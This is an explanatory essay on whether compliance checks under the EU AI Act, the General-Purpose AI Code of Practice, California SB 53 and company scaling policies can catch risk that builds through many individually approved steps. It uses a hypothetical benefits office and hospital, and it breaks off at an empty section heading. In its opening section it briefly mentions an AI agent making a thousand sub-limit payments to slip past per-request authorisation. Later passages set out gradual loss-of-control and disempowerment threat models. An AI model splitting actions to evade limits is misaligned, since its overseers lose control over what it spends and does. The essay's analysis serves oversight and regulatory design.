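# Can compliance checks on AI systems detect gradual, cumulative risk?

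## Compliance checks and cumulative risk: the basic ideas

Governments and companies control the risks of artificial intelligence largely through compliance checks. A compliance check tests, at a set moment, whether a system, a change or a decision meets a stated requirement. For example, before selling a model that screens job applications, a developer may have to show that the model's error rates for men and women differ by no more than a set margin. Such a test works well for a fault that already exists when the test is run. Cumulative risk is harder to test for because it becomes serious through many steps, none of which is serious alone.

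Under a permission regime, an action may not go ahead until a named party has approved it. For example, a hospital's safety board might have to sign off every update to a model that reads X-rays. Software can also give approval. An authorisation engine sits between an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks on its own) and the tools it uses, and allows or refuses each request. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) points to a weakness in engines that judge every request in isolation. They keep no record across requests, so they cannot apply a limit that depends on a sum. An agent with permission to make any payment under 100 euros could make a thousand of them. Preventing this requires keeping a running total of the effects of past decisions and consulting it before the next one.

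An audit is a review, by someone other than the operator, of whether the operator met its requirements over a period. For example, an outside firm might sample a year of a bank's AI credit decisions and check whether rejected applicants received reasons. Post-market monitoring is the collection of information about a system after its provider has put it on the market, as when the maker of a medical chatbot gathers error reports from clinics. Both cover more time than a test before release, but an auditor still has to know which systems to audit. *AI Trust OS* (2026), a proposal for continuous monitoring inside companies, argues that periodic compliance work assumes a known and stable list of systems, while real inventories are incomplete. The European Union's AI Act requires risk management for high-risk systems to be a "continuous iterative process". *Who judges the judges?* (2026) quotes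 this requirement and argues that the gap between declared compliance at deployment and actual compliance in use goes unmeasured.

### Three ways for risk to build up

In a hypothetical case, a public benefits office buys an AI system to rank incoming claims by urgency. At first, 10% of the system's decisions take effect without human review, while a caseworker reviews the other 90% and can change them. Over the following years, the office authorizes the system to send back incomplete forms, then to approve simple renewals, and then to suspend payments. Each change has a sensible reason, usually a backlog, and passes its compliance check.

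Small harms can add up in this office even while the system stays the same. Suppose the system tends to rank claims with handwritten doctors' letters too low, which delays them by a few days. Each delay is within the office's service standard, but a claimant with a chronic illness who renews every few months is delayed each time, and there may be thousands of such claimants.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe a similar pattern in chatbots. In an example they label as an illustration, a user keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every answer acknowledges the user's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no content rule, but over many sessions the assistant keeps confirming the same interpretation and the user finds alternatives harder to consider. Their firmer point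 is that someone who samples a system's outputs and finds none unacceptable has learned something about the outputs but rather little about sustained use. They call the resulting underestimate of harm "trajectory neglect".

Counting small failures would not be enough to solve this problem, because the order of events matters and a later answer can undo an earlier mistake. Cause is also hard to establish. If a user becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the user may have turned to it because of the isolation, or both. Repeated use can also help people; Li and colleagues cite studies in which users of AI companions felt less lonely for a while after use. Since a long history of use does not by itself show harm, an assessor has to name the bad outcome in advance and then look for it.

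Small approved changes can also add up to make a system very different from the one an assessor first examined. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a loss of control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. This happens partly because people need more AI to keep up once AI sets the pace of an operation, so delegating one task gives them a reason to delegate the next.

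Much depends on what the assessor compares each change with. A fixed baseline is a reference point that stays the same however many changes the office has approved, so the assessor compares every proposal with the office as it was at 10%. A moving baseline shifts to the latest approved version after each change, so the assessor compares the proposal only with last year's office, and the comparison leaves out the changes made before then. This loss can be expressed exactly in a formal model of approvals.

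The choice also affects triggers, the events or values that oblige someone to reassess or act. One trigger in the AI Act is a substantial modification, a change large enough to require a new conformity assessment (the check a high-risk system must pass before it goes on the market). Ten changes that each fall short of "substantial" may never trigger a new assessment.

The remaining route is that people slowly lose the ability to notice or correct errors. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Among other things, control requires a working loop in which someone senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. Each part can fail separately. Indicators can lag behind events or be too coarse, decisions can become rigid, and interventions can come at the wrong time.

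In the benefits office, the caseworkers who could spot a bad ranking from the file retire, and their successors have only ever confirmed rankings. The staff manual still gives them the right to overrule the system. This is drift, a slow change in a system's behaviour, use or surroundings that nobody decided on as a whole. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how the same thing could happen to a civilisation. Individually reasonable decisions could together weaken the institutions through which people challenge and revise arrangements, until formal authority remains but has no effective influence.

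Lost skill is probably the worst of the three routes for compliance checks. Approved changes and harms that add up leave the checker's ability intact, but lost skill means the person the check relies on can no longer do the job, and the check may still return passes. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues more generally that audits and certificates can create a false sense of control, because organisations learn to satisfy the formal categories while the harm moves somewhere less visible. The argument is conceptual and doesn't show how often this happens.

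### Decisive and accumulative risk

Two hypotheses extend this reasoning from one office to a whole society. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) compares them as accounts of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could not recover. In the conventional, decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system with harmful goals causes the catastrophe abruptly. Kasirzadeh's alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which many AI systems cause smaller disruptions that interact and weaken society's resilience, until a triggering event leads to an irreversible collapse.

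A thought experiment set in 2040 illustrates how these risks could accumulate. AI-made disinformation has polluted public debate, attackers gain access through household devices, surveillance has worn down trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets that were already unstable crash, people who no longer believe official information riot, and governments with crises at home fail to coordinate. A society with sound markets and trusted institutions might well recover from the same blackout. The cyberattack therefore determines when the collapse happens, but recovery depends on how much resilience society has already lost. An assessor who examined each AI system separately would have found no existential risk in most of them.

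To the objection that no one could track so many interacting effects, Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is a reason to build monitoring. Several bodies would each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk. The reply is only partly satisfying, because a compliance check needs a value to test against and the paper leaves the value of the critical thresholds to other work.

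The most serious published objection to gradual scenarios is sociological. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that they contain only feedback that reinforces risk and leave out the feedback that would slow it, namely public alarm, organised resistance, open conflict, and institutions that adapt at different speeds in different countries. It would be historically unusual for a society to slide into catastrophe without resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and screenwriters have more recently gone on strike for rules on AI.

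This objection goes a little too far as a reading of Kasirzadeh. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk is a zigzag that allows for local recoveries, and Kasirzadeh asks in a note what signs would show that corrective feedback can no longer contain an escalating process. But the objection is right that the paper doesn't explain who would resist or how. It gives reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but doesn't show that resistance would come in time. Jedlička grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that society might follow the gradual path for a long period before any resistance erupts. Compliance checks are themselves one of the corrective forces in dispute, so the existence of such forces doesn't settle whether the checks work.

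### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that this risk needs no triggering event. People steer the economy, culture and the state partly by explicit means such as voting and buying. Less visibly, these systems also serve people because they have always needed human workers, thinkers and citizens to run. If AI replaces human labour and judgement step by step, both kinds of influence weaken. A state that no longer depends on its citizens' work, for example, has less reason to represent them. This can happen without any AI system seizing anything or disobeying anyone, because the small losses of influence add up as each firm or ministry adopts a cheaper and better tool.

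The transition may have no visible starting point. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later with autonomous AI. A formal model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives some support to the economic part of the argument. In the model, competition among AIs for human partners raises the share that humans receive, but only up to a ceiling, which falls to zero as AI stops depending on humans. This result follows from the model's assumptions, and the model doesn't predict whether or how fast that dependence will disappear.

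Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, gives the main objection to the hypothesis, which is that its convincing versions either rely on misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its users don't share, or end with power in the hands of a few people. Humans who lose their wages can still own capital, AI can invest it for them, and states can tax whatever AI earns. Davidson also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose power if truthful AI advisers told them it was happening. Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. This number deserves little weight because it comes from rough notes written after a couple of days' thought.

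One of the paper's authors replied in a comment, *Also very rough response*, that an institution's AI will serve the institution and not the person nominally in charge. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the monarch's name, though the monarch long ago stopped deciding how much to collect or how to spend it. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their powers quietly, since one was beheaded and another deposed. The example therefore offers some support to both sides, and the underlying disagreement seems to be about coordination. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an author of the original paper says the crux is whether collective action gets easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together, and is uncertain about the answer.

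Davidson's second argument, which bears more directly on checks, is that a gradual risk gives people time to understand it and respond, so most of the work can wait. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) uses the name "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument" for the general claim that humanity will have several separate opportunities to step in. The argument is weakest at the early opportunities, when people have to recognise the problem and coordinate while little seems wrong, and the extra time helps only if someone is measuring something that changes as the risk grows.

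### Structural state and the question to answer

Accuracy is the usual candidate for what compliance checks should measure, but it can miss cumulative risk. Two benefits offices could use systems that make the same errors at the same rate. One office could go back to deciding claims by hand next Monday, while the other has let its trained staff go and rebuilt its payment schedule around the system. An accuracy test gives both the same result, but they differ in structural state, the lasting facts about how a system is embedded: its authority, who depends on it, who can overrule it and how hard it is to undo.

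The share of unreviewed decisions, which starts at 10%, is the easiest fact of this kind to count. Other candidate measures concern dependence and how hard reversal would be. The share will vary from month to month because claims differ, and people will soon ignore a method that reports every fluctuation. A method's false alarm rate is how often it signals a change when there is no underlying change.

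The question is which checks at set moments, if any, can detect a risk that builds up through individually acceptable steps. In the office example, suppose the unreviewed share rises from 10% through a series of changes that all pass. Does any check fail, or any trigger require someone to act, while the office can still realistically go back?

The text of current rules can show what someone has to examine and when. Formal argument can show what follows from stated assumptions. Case reports from other regulated fields can show that a kind of failure has happened, but seldom how often. Experiments and field studies can show whether reviewers notice gradual change, and observation of AI in use can show whether authority and reliance are shifting. Tests of trend-following methods can show how quickly they detect a change and how many false alarms come with that speed.

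## What current AI rules check, when, and against what

Of current AI rules, the EU AI Act deals with change in the most detail. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) and AI for listed uses such as hiring, education and policing (Annex III). Annex III also covers systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or revoke them. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. In the benefits example, the software vendor is the provider and the office is the deployer.

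### When a change requires a new assessment

The conformity assessment covers the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Article 43, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, provides for an outside assessor in only one of the eight Annex III areas, biometrics. In the other seven, the provider follows an internal control procedure, so the vendor of the benefits software would assess its own product. The Commission can bring in outside assessors for these areas later.

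A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3 in the European Commission's edition defines this as a change, made after the system goes on the market, that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements or modify the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The European Commission's *Recital 128* is slightly broader, since it includes changes that "may affect" compliance. Recitals guide the reading of an EU law but create no duties of their own, so a provider who wants fewer assessments can rely on the article's narrower definition.

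This definition uses what the initial assessment covered as a fixed baseline. When a requirement is a number, this baseline is enough to catch a slow decline. Suppose the vendor's documentation promises at least 90% accuracy and the system starts at 95%. If each update lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, the eleventh brings it to 89.5%, and a provider who tests only that update will still find the failure.

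Most of the Act's requirements are not numerical, though. For example, people must be able to oversee the system effectively, and its accuracy must be appropriate to its purpose. A provider can honestly judge that each update leaves oversight about as effective as before. The definition also refers to "a change" in the singular. This could mean the whole difference between the assessed system and today's, which would serve the rule's purpose better, but nothing in Article 3, Article 43 or recital 128 requires that reading.

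The technical file helps only a little. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the provider to describe the relevant changes it has made over the system's life and to state how each version relates to earlier ones. An inspector could work out the total change from this list, but the provider isn't required to, and the list leaves out changes made by the deployer.

The European Commission could settle the matter in its guidelines on substantial modification. *Article 96* of the AI Act requires it to issue them but sets no deadline. They had not been issued by June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank. The paper recommends that the Commission consider a "backstop mechanism", a periodic reassessment of whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification.

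The recommendation is cautious, and CERRE adds that the benefit must be weighed against the extra compliance work. Otherwise CERRE argues for leaving routine updates alone, so that companies don't put off improvements for fear of a new assessment. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared. CERRE still sees a risk that permissive treatment of single updates could "hollow out" the rule, which is telling given its sympathy for companies' concerns.

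Existing EU product law gives the cumulative reading some support. The Commission's 2022 Blue Guide, which explains product rules across many sectors, treats a change as substantial if it alters the hazard or raises the level of risk. CERRE summarises the test as whether the product has left the "envelope of the original risk assessment". A series of small changes can take a product outside that envelope, as can a single change. But the Blue Guide isn't binding, and it allows software updates to count as maintenance as long as they don't affect compliance, which again raises the question of whether to judge updates one at a time.

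### Changes declared in advance

A provider can also avoid a new assessment by declaring changes beforehand. For systems that continue learning after sale, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined at the initial assessment and recorded in the technical file. The provider must also explain in the file how the system will stay compliant as it changes. The general definition similarly excludes changes to other systems that were foreseen or planned in the initial assessment.

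Such a plan can help or hinder the detection of cumulative risk, depending on how the provider writes it. A plan might let the vendor retrain the benefits system whenever it likes, as long as the error rate for disabled claimants never exceeds 4%. That limits the cumulative change from all retrainings. Another plan might allow any retraining that raises the error rate by less than half a point. Eight retrainings could then take the rate from 4% to nearly 8% while staying within the plan. The Act requires a "detailed description" of the changes but doesn't prescribe which kind of limit to use. CERRE reads the exemption as ending where changes exceed the limits in the risk assessment, but this helps detect cumulative risk only if those limits apply to the cumulative change.

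The provider also chooses how much the first assessment covers. A broad assessment costs more initially but spares the provider and its customers new assessments later. If the vendor describes its product from the start as software for ranking, renewing and suspending benefits, the office can move from one of those uses to the next without modifying the assessed purpose.

### Growth within an approved use

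CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department later uses the system to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Together, these changes probably count as a substantial modification unless the first assessment anticipated them.

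The answer is less certain when the retailer makes only one smaller change. It might use the system for every vacancy in the company, or periodically retrain it on the latest twelve months of applications, which could shift its performance across demographic groups. It might lower the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu, which changes the risk without changing the code or the training data. Or the vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer one. In the retraining case, the baseline moves with the data, because after a year the twelve-month window contains none of the original applications.

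The same distinction applies to the benefits office. While the system only ranks claims, its provider might argue that it performs a preparatory task without significant risk, and Article 6 lets providers classify some such systems as not high-risk. That exception would be hard to apply if the system could suspend payments, because revoking benefits is on the Annex III list. Whoever makes that change becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must have it assessed. So at least one step in the story triggers an assessment under the Act, unless the original assessment already covered that step.

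It is much weaker on the share of decisions made without review, the number that matters most in the example. Suppose the system approves simple renewals without review when its confidence is above 95%, and the office lowers this setting to 90% and later to 80%. The share of unreviewed decisions might go from 10% to 40%, while the system still does the same kind of work. The vendor foresaw the change, since it built the setting. A new assessment would be due only if someone concluded that the setting had gone beyond what the first assessment covered and that human oversight no longer met the requirement. CERRE says future guidelines should address changes to oversight arrangements, which would help here.

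The definition does not cover loss of skill among staff, because that can happen without any change to the AI system. For example, the last caseworker who can rank a claim by hand may retire.

### Four hospital systems that passed

Risk can also build up between systems. In CERRE's second example, a large hospital runs four AI systems from different vendors. Each has passed its own conformity assessment and works acceptably by itself.

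System A estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications within 30 days of an operation. System B recommends doses to the anaesthetist, with more cautious doses for patients A rates as high-risk. After the operation, System C monitors the patient's vital signs and alerts ward staff if they worsen. It uses tight alarm limits for patients A rates as high-risk and looser limits for those rated low-risk, to avoid constant false alarms. System D helps allocate beds and plan discharges, partly based on C's estimate of how likely a patient is to deteriorate.

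The vendor of A then recalibrates the model on a larger and more recent group of patients and releases an update that is more accurate for elderly people. The vendor declared this kind of change in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification.

However, B and C were built around the old scores. Suppose that a 78-year-old whom the old version rated as high-risk now gets a lower and more accurate rating. C responds by loosening the alarm limits. Its vendor tested those limits on patients whom the old version called low-risk, and most of them were perhaps younger and showed trouble earlier. The ward may now get its warning too late. D receives the same optimistic estimate from C and may suggest moving the patient out of intensive care. (The patient is an invention to show the mechanism. CERRE makes the general point that B and C may receive inputs outside the range on which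 they were validated.)

None of the parties fails a check. The vendor of A made a permitted change that improved its product. The vendors of B, C and D have nothing to reassess because they haven't changed anything. The hospital connected the four systems, but the Act has no assessment for the combination itself. It is also unclear who would be responsible for such an assessment. CERRE finds it "not obvious" how to locate a substantial modification among interacting systems or how to divide responsibility for it.

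The vendors also can't count on hearing about each other's changes. According to CERRE, the Act largely lacks procedures for companies in the chain to notify each other about modifications. It doesn't appear to require a third party who modifies a system to tell the original provider directly.

The example is hypothetical and includes only one update. In a real hospital, all four systems would be updated over several years, and each update could shift the inputs of the other systems. A periodic count of A's changes, as in CERRE's backstop proposal, would not reveal the problem, since A has improved. Someone would have to test the four systems together after each update and compare the results with those from the day the hospital first connected them.

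### Assistants without a first assessment

A system cannot be compared with its first assessment if it never had one. General-purpose assistants such as chatbots are usually sold without a high-risk purpose, so no conformity assessment records what they were for. CERRE describes a company that licenses an assistant for all its employees. HR staff begin using it to summarise CVs, while still ranking candidates themselves, and some then use it to systematically compare candidates' skills and experience. At some point the assistant may have become a hiring tool, although no manager decided to use it as one.

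The Act's definition of intended purpose makes gradual changes in use hard to detect. The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, and these stay the same when employees start using the system differently. CERRE asks for guidance on such changes, and on assistants that can plan and use tools and might therefore enter a high-risk area by themselves. However, a low threshold would turn many ordinary employers into providers of high-risk systems because of a few summaries.

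A separate test applies to the models underneath such assistants. A company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses the computing power used for the modification as an indicator of such a change. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, reports that the Commission set the thresholds relatively high and expects few companies to reach them. Such a threshold detects one large modification, but it detects many small ones only if their computing power is added together.

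### The new dates

The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its stated reasons include delays in technical standards and in appointing national authorities.

Systems already in use before those dates come under the Act only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". This test is similar to the one for substantial modification and has the same weakness, that small changes can add up without triggering it. Vendors may even keep selling new units of an old type without certification as long as its design stays the same. A private employer could therefore keep an old hiring system outside the Act for many years by making only modest changes to it.

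Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This is the most useful provision for the benefits office, because a fixed date applies even if nobody notices that a change was large. But it applies only once, and if the office buys its system in 2027, the system may be given more and more authority for three years before that date.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

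Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way to meet them. Its Safety and Security chapter covers systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from a model's high capabilities. Such codes have limited legal effect, according to the amending act on EUR-Lex, and signing one creates no legal presumption that a company complies.

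Several of the chapter's commitments are better suited to detecting slow change than the rules for high-risk systems are. Signatories run a full risk assessment before release and lighter evaluations over the model's life, at trigger points they define themselves, for example by elapsed time, computing power or the number of people with access. Under Measure 3.5, they also monitor the model after release to check whether its risks are still acceptable.

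Measure 7.6 sets out when a company must update its Model Report, which explains to the Commission's AI Office why the company considers a model's risks acceptable. The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined this explanation, which can include a material change in how people use the model. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months. Like the 2030 deadline, this requirement applies even if no single change was large.

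One of the exceptions to the six-month rule applies when the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report. This makes sense for risks that come from the model itself, but it fits the benefits example poorly, because the software could stay the same for two years while the office dismisses the staff who could take over its work. The company would still have to update its report if it learned of the dismissals and thought them material, but it would have no fixed date on which to check for them.

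The chapter's description of systemic risk also leans toward fast-moving harm. Appendix 1.2.2 lists characteristics that contribute to a risk being systemic, including high velocity, which means that harm could arrive faster than people can respond. The list does not include slow build-up. It does include risks that compound or cascade and risks that are hard to reverse, so a company could place gradual dependence under those headings, but someone in the company would have to argue for doing so.

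The Code also allows companies to do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Under Appendix 2, the company must not foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant capability benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company must also not know of any difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk. If the model meets these conditions, the company can skip some further steps, including evaluation by independent outside experts and the six-monthly update. The United States clears many medical devices through a comparable procedure.

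It seems that a company could use a model that passed this test as the reference for its next model, comparing model B with A and then C with B. A reference model must have gone through the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. Passing the comparison waives particular steps of the assessment but doesn't appear to cancel it, and the appendix has no express rule against using an exempted model as a reference.

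The appendix lets a company disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk. In such a chain, five disregarded gains could make the last model noticeably more capable than the first. However, the company must allow for uncertainty in each comparison, and it can't use a reference model if it has other reasons to doubt that the model's risks are acceptable. These conditions should keep a careless company from extending the chain very far, but a requirement to compare every model with the last one that outside experts had examined would do so more reliably.

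### Rules in the United States

American rules focus on the most capable models. A June 2026 federal framework covers government access to these models before release. A test at that stage may show that a model can help with a cyberattack, but it can't show how much authority customers will have given the model two years later.

California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and to review that framework at least once a year. The developer also has to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. It decides for itself which modifications are substantial, but its framework has to explain how. It also has to send a state office regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models, by default every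 three months, and report critical safety incidents.

SB 53 does measure one thing cumulatively, which is the computing power used to train a model. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the original training, later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the training into small stages. So legislators can write a cumulative rule when the quantity is easy to add up.

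However, SB 53's central term, "catastrophic risk", covers only risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, "arising from a single incident". A thousand payments wrongly suspended in separate cases would not qualify, and neither would a slow loss of the ability to run an office without AI. A developer may still choose to discuss such risks in its framework.

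### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

The frameworks SB 53 requires grew out of policies the leading AI companies had already adopted voluntarily. These policies are based on capability thresholds. A company names a dangerous ability, such as giving a person with basic training real help in making a biological weapon, and commits to stronger safeguards before it deploys a model with that ability. It then tests its models periodically to see how close they are to the threshold.

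A threshold of this kind is a fixed baseline for capability. If twenty successive models each improve a little, one will eventually cross the threshold, even if it is only slightly better than the model before it. This is an advantage over the "similarly safe or safer" test.

Early versions of these policies also used accumulated change to decide when to test. In its first Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024), Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better methods) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Both companies have since revised their policies. Basing tests on accumulated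 change is still a good idea, because many small training runs can trigger the same test as a single large run.

But these thresholds concern what a model can do, so the benefits office could hand over 90% of its decisions to a model far below every threshold. The company that has to respect a threshold can also rewrite it, and after a series of modest revisions the baseline would no longer be fixed.

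### Whether monitoring duties already cover slow risks

Defenders of the current rules can answer that the law relies on monitoring, not checks on single changes, to detect slow risks. The European Commission's *Article 72* obliges providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data "actively and systematically" throughout a system's lifetime. The data must allow providers to evaluate "continuous compliance", and where relevant providers must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The European Commission's *Recital 155* links this duty to the possible risks of systems that keep learning after sale. CERRE similarly recommends leaving routine updates outside the modification rules because the monitoring duties "apply in any case".

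Article 26 of the Act also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and to pass relevant information back to the provider. Under Article 27, a public body must assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses a high-risk system. The assessment includes a description of how humans will oversee the system, and the body must update the assessment when it considers that something in it has changed.

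Monitoring under Article 72 works well for some slow risks. If the benefits system gradually becomes less accurate for people with handwritten doctors' letters, a provider that follows Article 72 properly should be able to see it in the data. In the hospital, the vendor of C has a duty to watch for late alarms and a reason to investigate changes in the scores it receives from A. It could discover the problem this way, though probably only after some patients had been affected.

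The Act covers changes in structural state less well. Article 72 requires providers to collect data on the system's performance and compare it with the Act's requirements. The share of decisions made without review, the number of caseworkers who can still decide a claim by hand and the time it would take to go back to doing so are facts about the office rather than the system's performance. A conscientious provider could include them because they bear on the requirement of human oversight, but the office would have to supply them, and the article refers only to data that deployers "may" provide.

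Article 72 also leaves out most of what would turn data into a warning. It doesn't specify how often providers must review the data, what they must compare it with, or how large a trend requires a response. Each provider decides these in its own monitoring plan. The Commission originally had the power to impose a common template for such plans, but the 2026 amendments removed that power. The amending act on EUR-Lex cites flexibility for providers as an advantage of this change and instead calls for Commission guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. That template is probably the easiest place in EU law to add a fixed baseline and a running total, though providers could decline to use it.

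Even when a provider detects a trend, the rules may not require it to act. A provider must correct a system when it has reason to think the system no longer complies, but a system that is slowly getting worse may comply for a long time. The duty to report serious incidents doesn't solve this problem, because Article 3 defines these as incidents or malfunctions that lead to results such as death, serious damage to health or a breach of fundamental rights law. People would seldom see thousands of delays of a few days, each within the service standard, as an incident.

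The duty to update the fundamental rights assessment comes closest to covering the office's structural state, because it includes human oversight and falls on the organisation that knows the facts. It applies when the office "considers" that something has changed. An office that compares itself with last year may see no change, and the Act doesn't require it to compare itself with the year it began.

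| Rule | What triggers a check | What the system is compared with | Are past changes added up? | Who must act on a trend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: conformity assessment | First sale; a substantial modification | The Act's requirements and the initial assessment | No rule requires it; the technical file only lists the provider's changes | Nobody until a change counts as substantial; then whoever made it |
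| EU AI Act: monitoring after sale | Continuous, under the provider's own plan | The Act's requirements | Possible, but not required | The provider, once it has reason to think the system no longer complies |
| EU AI Act: fundamental rights assessment | First use; later, the deployer's own view that something has changed | The deployer's earlier description | Not required | The deployer, which must update the assessment |
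| EU Code of Practice | Release; trigger points the company defines; every six months for top models, with exceptions | The company's own risk criteria, or a reference model | Partly, through the six-month updates | The company, if its case for safety is materially undermined |
| California SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model; yearly review of the framework | The developer's published framework | Computing power: yes. Harms: no | The developer, as far as its framework provides |
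| Company frameworks | Set by each company; early versions used accumulated training progress | Fixed capability thresholds, which the company can revise | Capability: in effect, yes. Authority in use: no | The company, when a model reaches a threshold |

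## Why a series of passed checks can add up to a harmful total

Few current rules require anyone to add up past changes. A simple model of the benefits office shows what can happen when nobody does.

### Small steps from a moving baseline

Suppose the office may raise its share of unreviewed decisions as long as the new share is less than 1 percentage point above that of the latest approved version. If the office raises the share by 0.9 points each time, forty changes in a row will pass, and together they will take the share from 10% to 46%.

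Now suppose the rule uses a fixed baseline and limits the total rise to 5 points, so that s(n) − s(0) ≤ 5. Five changes bring the share to 14.5%. The sixth would bring it to 15.4%, so it fails the check.

| Change | Share afterwards | Rise since the last version | Limit of less than 1 point per change | Rise since the start | Total limit of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10.9% | 0.9 | Pass | 0.9 | Pass |
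| 5th | 14.5% | 0.9 | Pass | 4.5 | Pass |
| 6th | 15.4% | 0.9 | Pass | 5.4 | Fail |
| 40th | 46.0% | 0.9 | Pass | 36.0 | Fail |

A stricter limit per change would only delay the result. If the office had to keep each increase below half a point, it could still reach 46% in eighty changes of 0.45 points. A relative limit is worse because the permitted increase grows with the share. If each change may raise the share by less than a tenth of its current value, eighteen changes of 9% take it from 10% to about 47%.

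The model shows that the per-change rule sets no upper limit on the share, so the rule can't protect the office if some level is dangerous. It doesn't show that 46% is dangerous. But suppose the caseworkers see too few claims to stay in practice once the share passes 30%. The 23rd change crosses that line, but it is the same size as the 22nd and the 24th, so a reviewer who looks only at size has no reason to stop it.

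The 5-point limit is an equally arbitrary sign of danger, but it is useful because someone has to decide about the total at the sixth proposal. If the office then resets the baseline to 14.5% and allows another 5 points, it is using a moving baseline again, with larger steps.

### Rare failures in large numbers

Risk can also add up while the system stays the same. Suppose the office makes 100,000 decisions a year, so that at the start 10,000 take effect without review. Each of these has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a loss that nobody can undo, such as an eviction after a wrongly suspended payment. The chance that a single decision causes no such loss is 1 − p, with p = 0.0001. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all N of them cause none is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one loss is therefore

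P = 1 − (1 − p)^N,

which is about 63% for N = 10,000. If the unreviewed share rises to 46%, N becomes 46,000 and P rises to about 99%, with no change in the error rate.

A test before release would probably miss this. An assessor who examined 1,000 sample decisions would find no failure about 90% of the time, and would be right to report that errors are rare.

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, use the formula to argue that organisations mistake low error rates for low overall risk. In their model, the number of AI actions grows with "decision-energy density", the rate at which a system makes decisions multiplied by their average impact and their reach. Their result assumes that the average p stays above some positive floor. If improvements cut p tenfold whenever volume grew tenfold, the overall risk would stay about the same. The paper is theoretical and has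 no data on whether p stays above a floor or keeps falling as volume grows.

Shu and Wei also assume that actions are "conditionally independent given the state", meaning that once the system's state is known, one failure doesn't make another more likely. Real failures often have a shared cause. In the extreme case, the only danger is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a faulty update spoils all 10,000 decisions at once. Each decision is as risky as before, but the chance of any loss falls from 63% to 0.01%, and a loss would affect 10,000 people.

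The expected number of losses, N × p, is one in both cases, because expected values add whether or not the failures are independent. An office that wants to limit its total risk can therefore rely on this number more safely than on P, but it would still need to assess separately how bad the worst day could be.

### Harmless apart, harmful together

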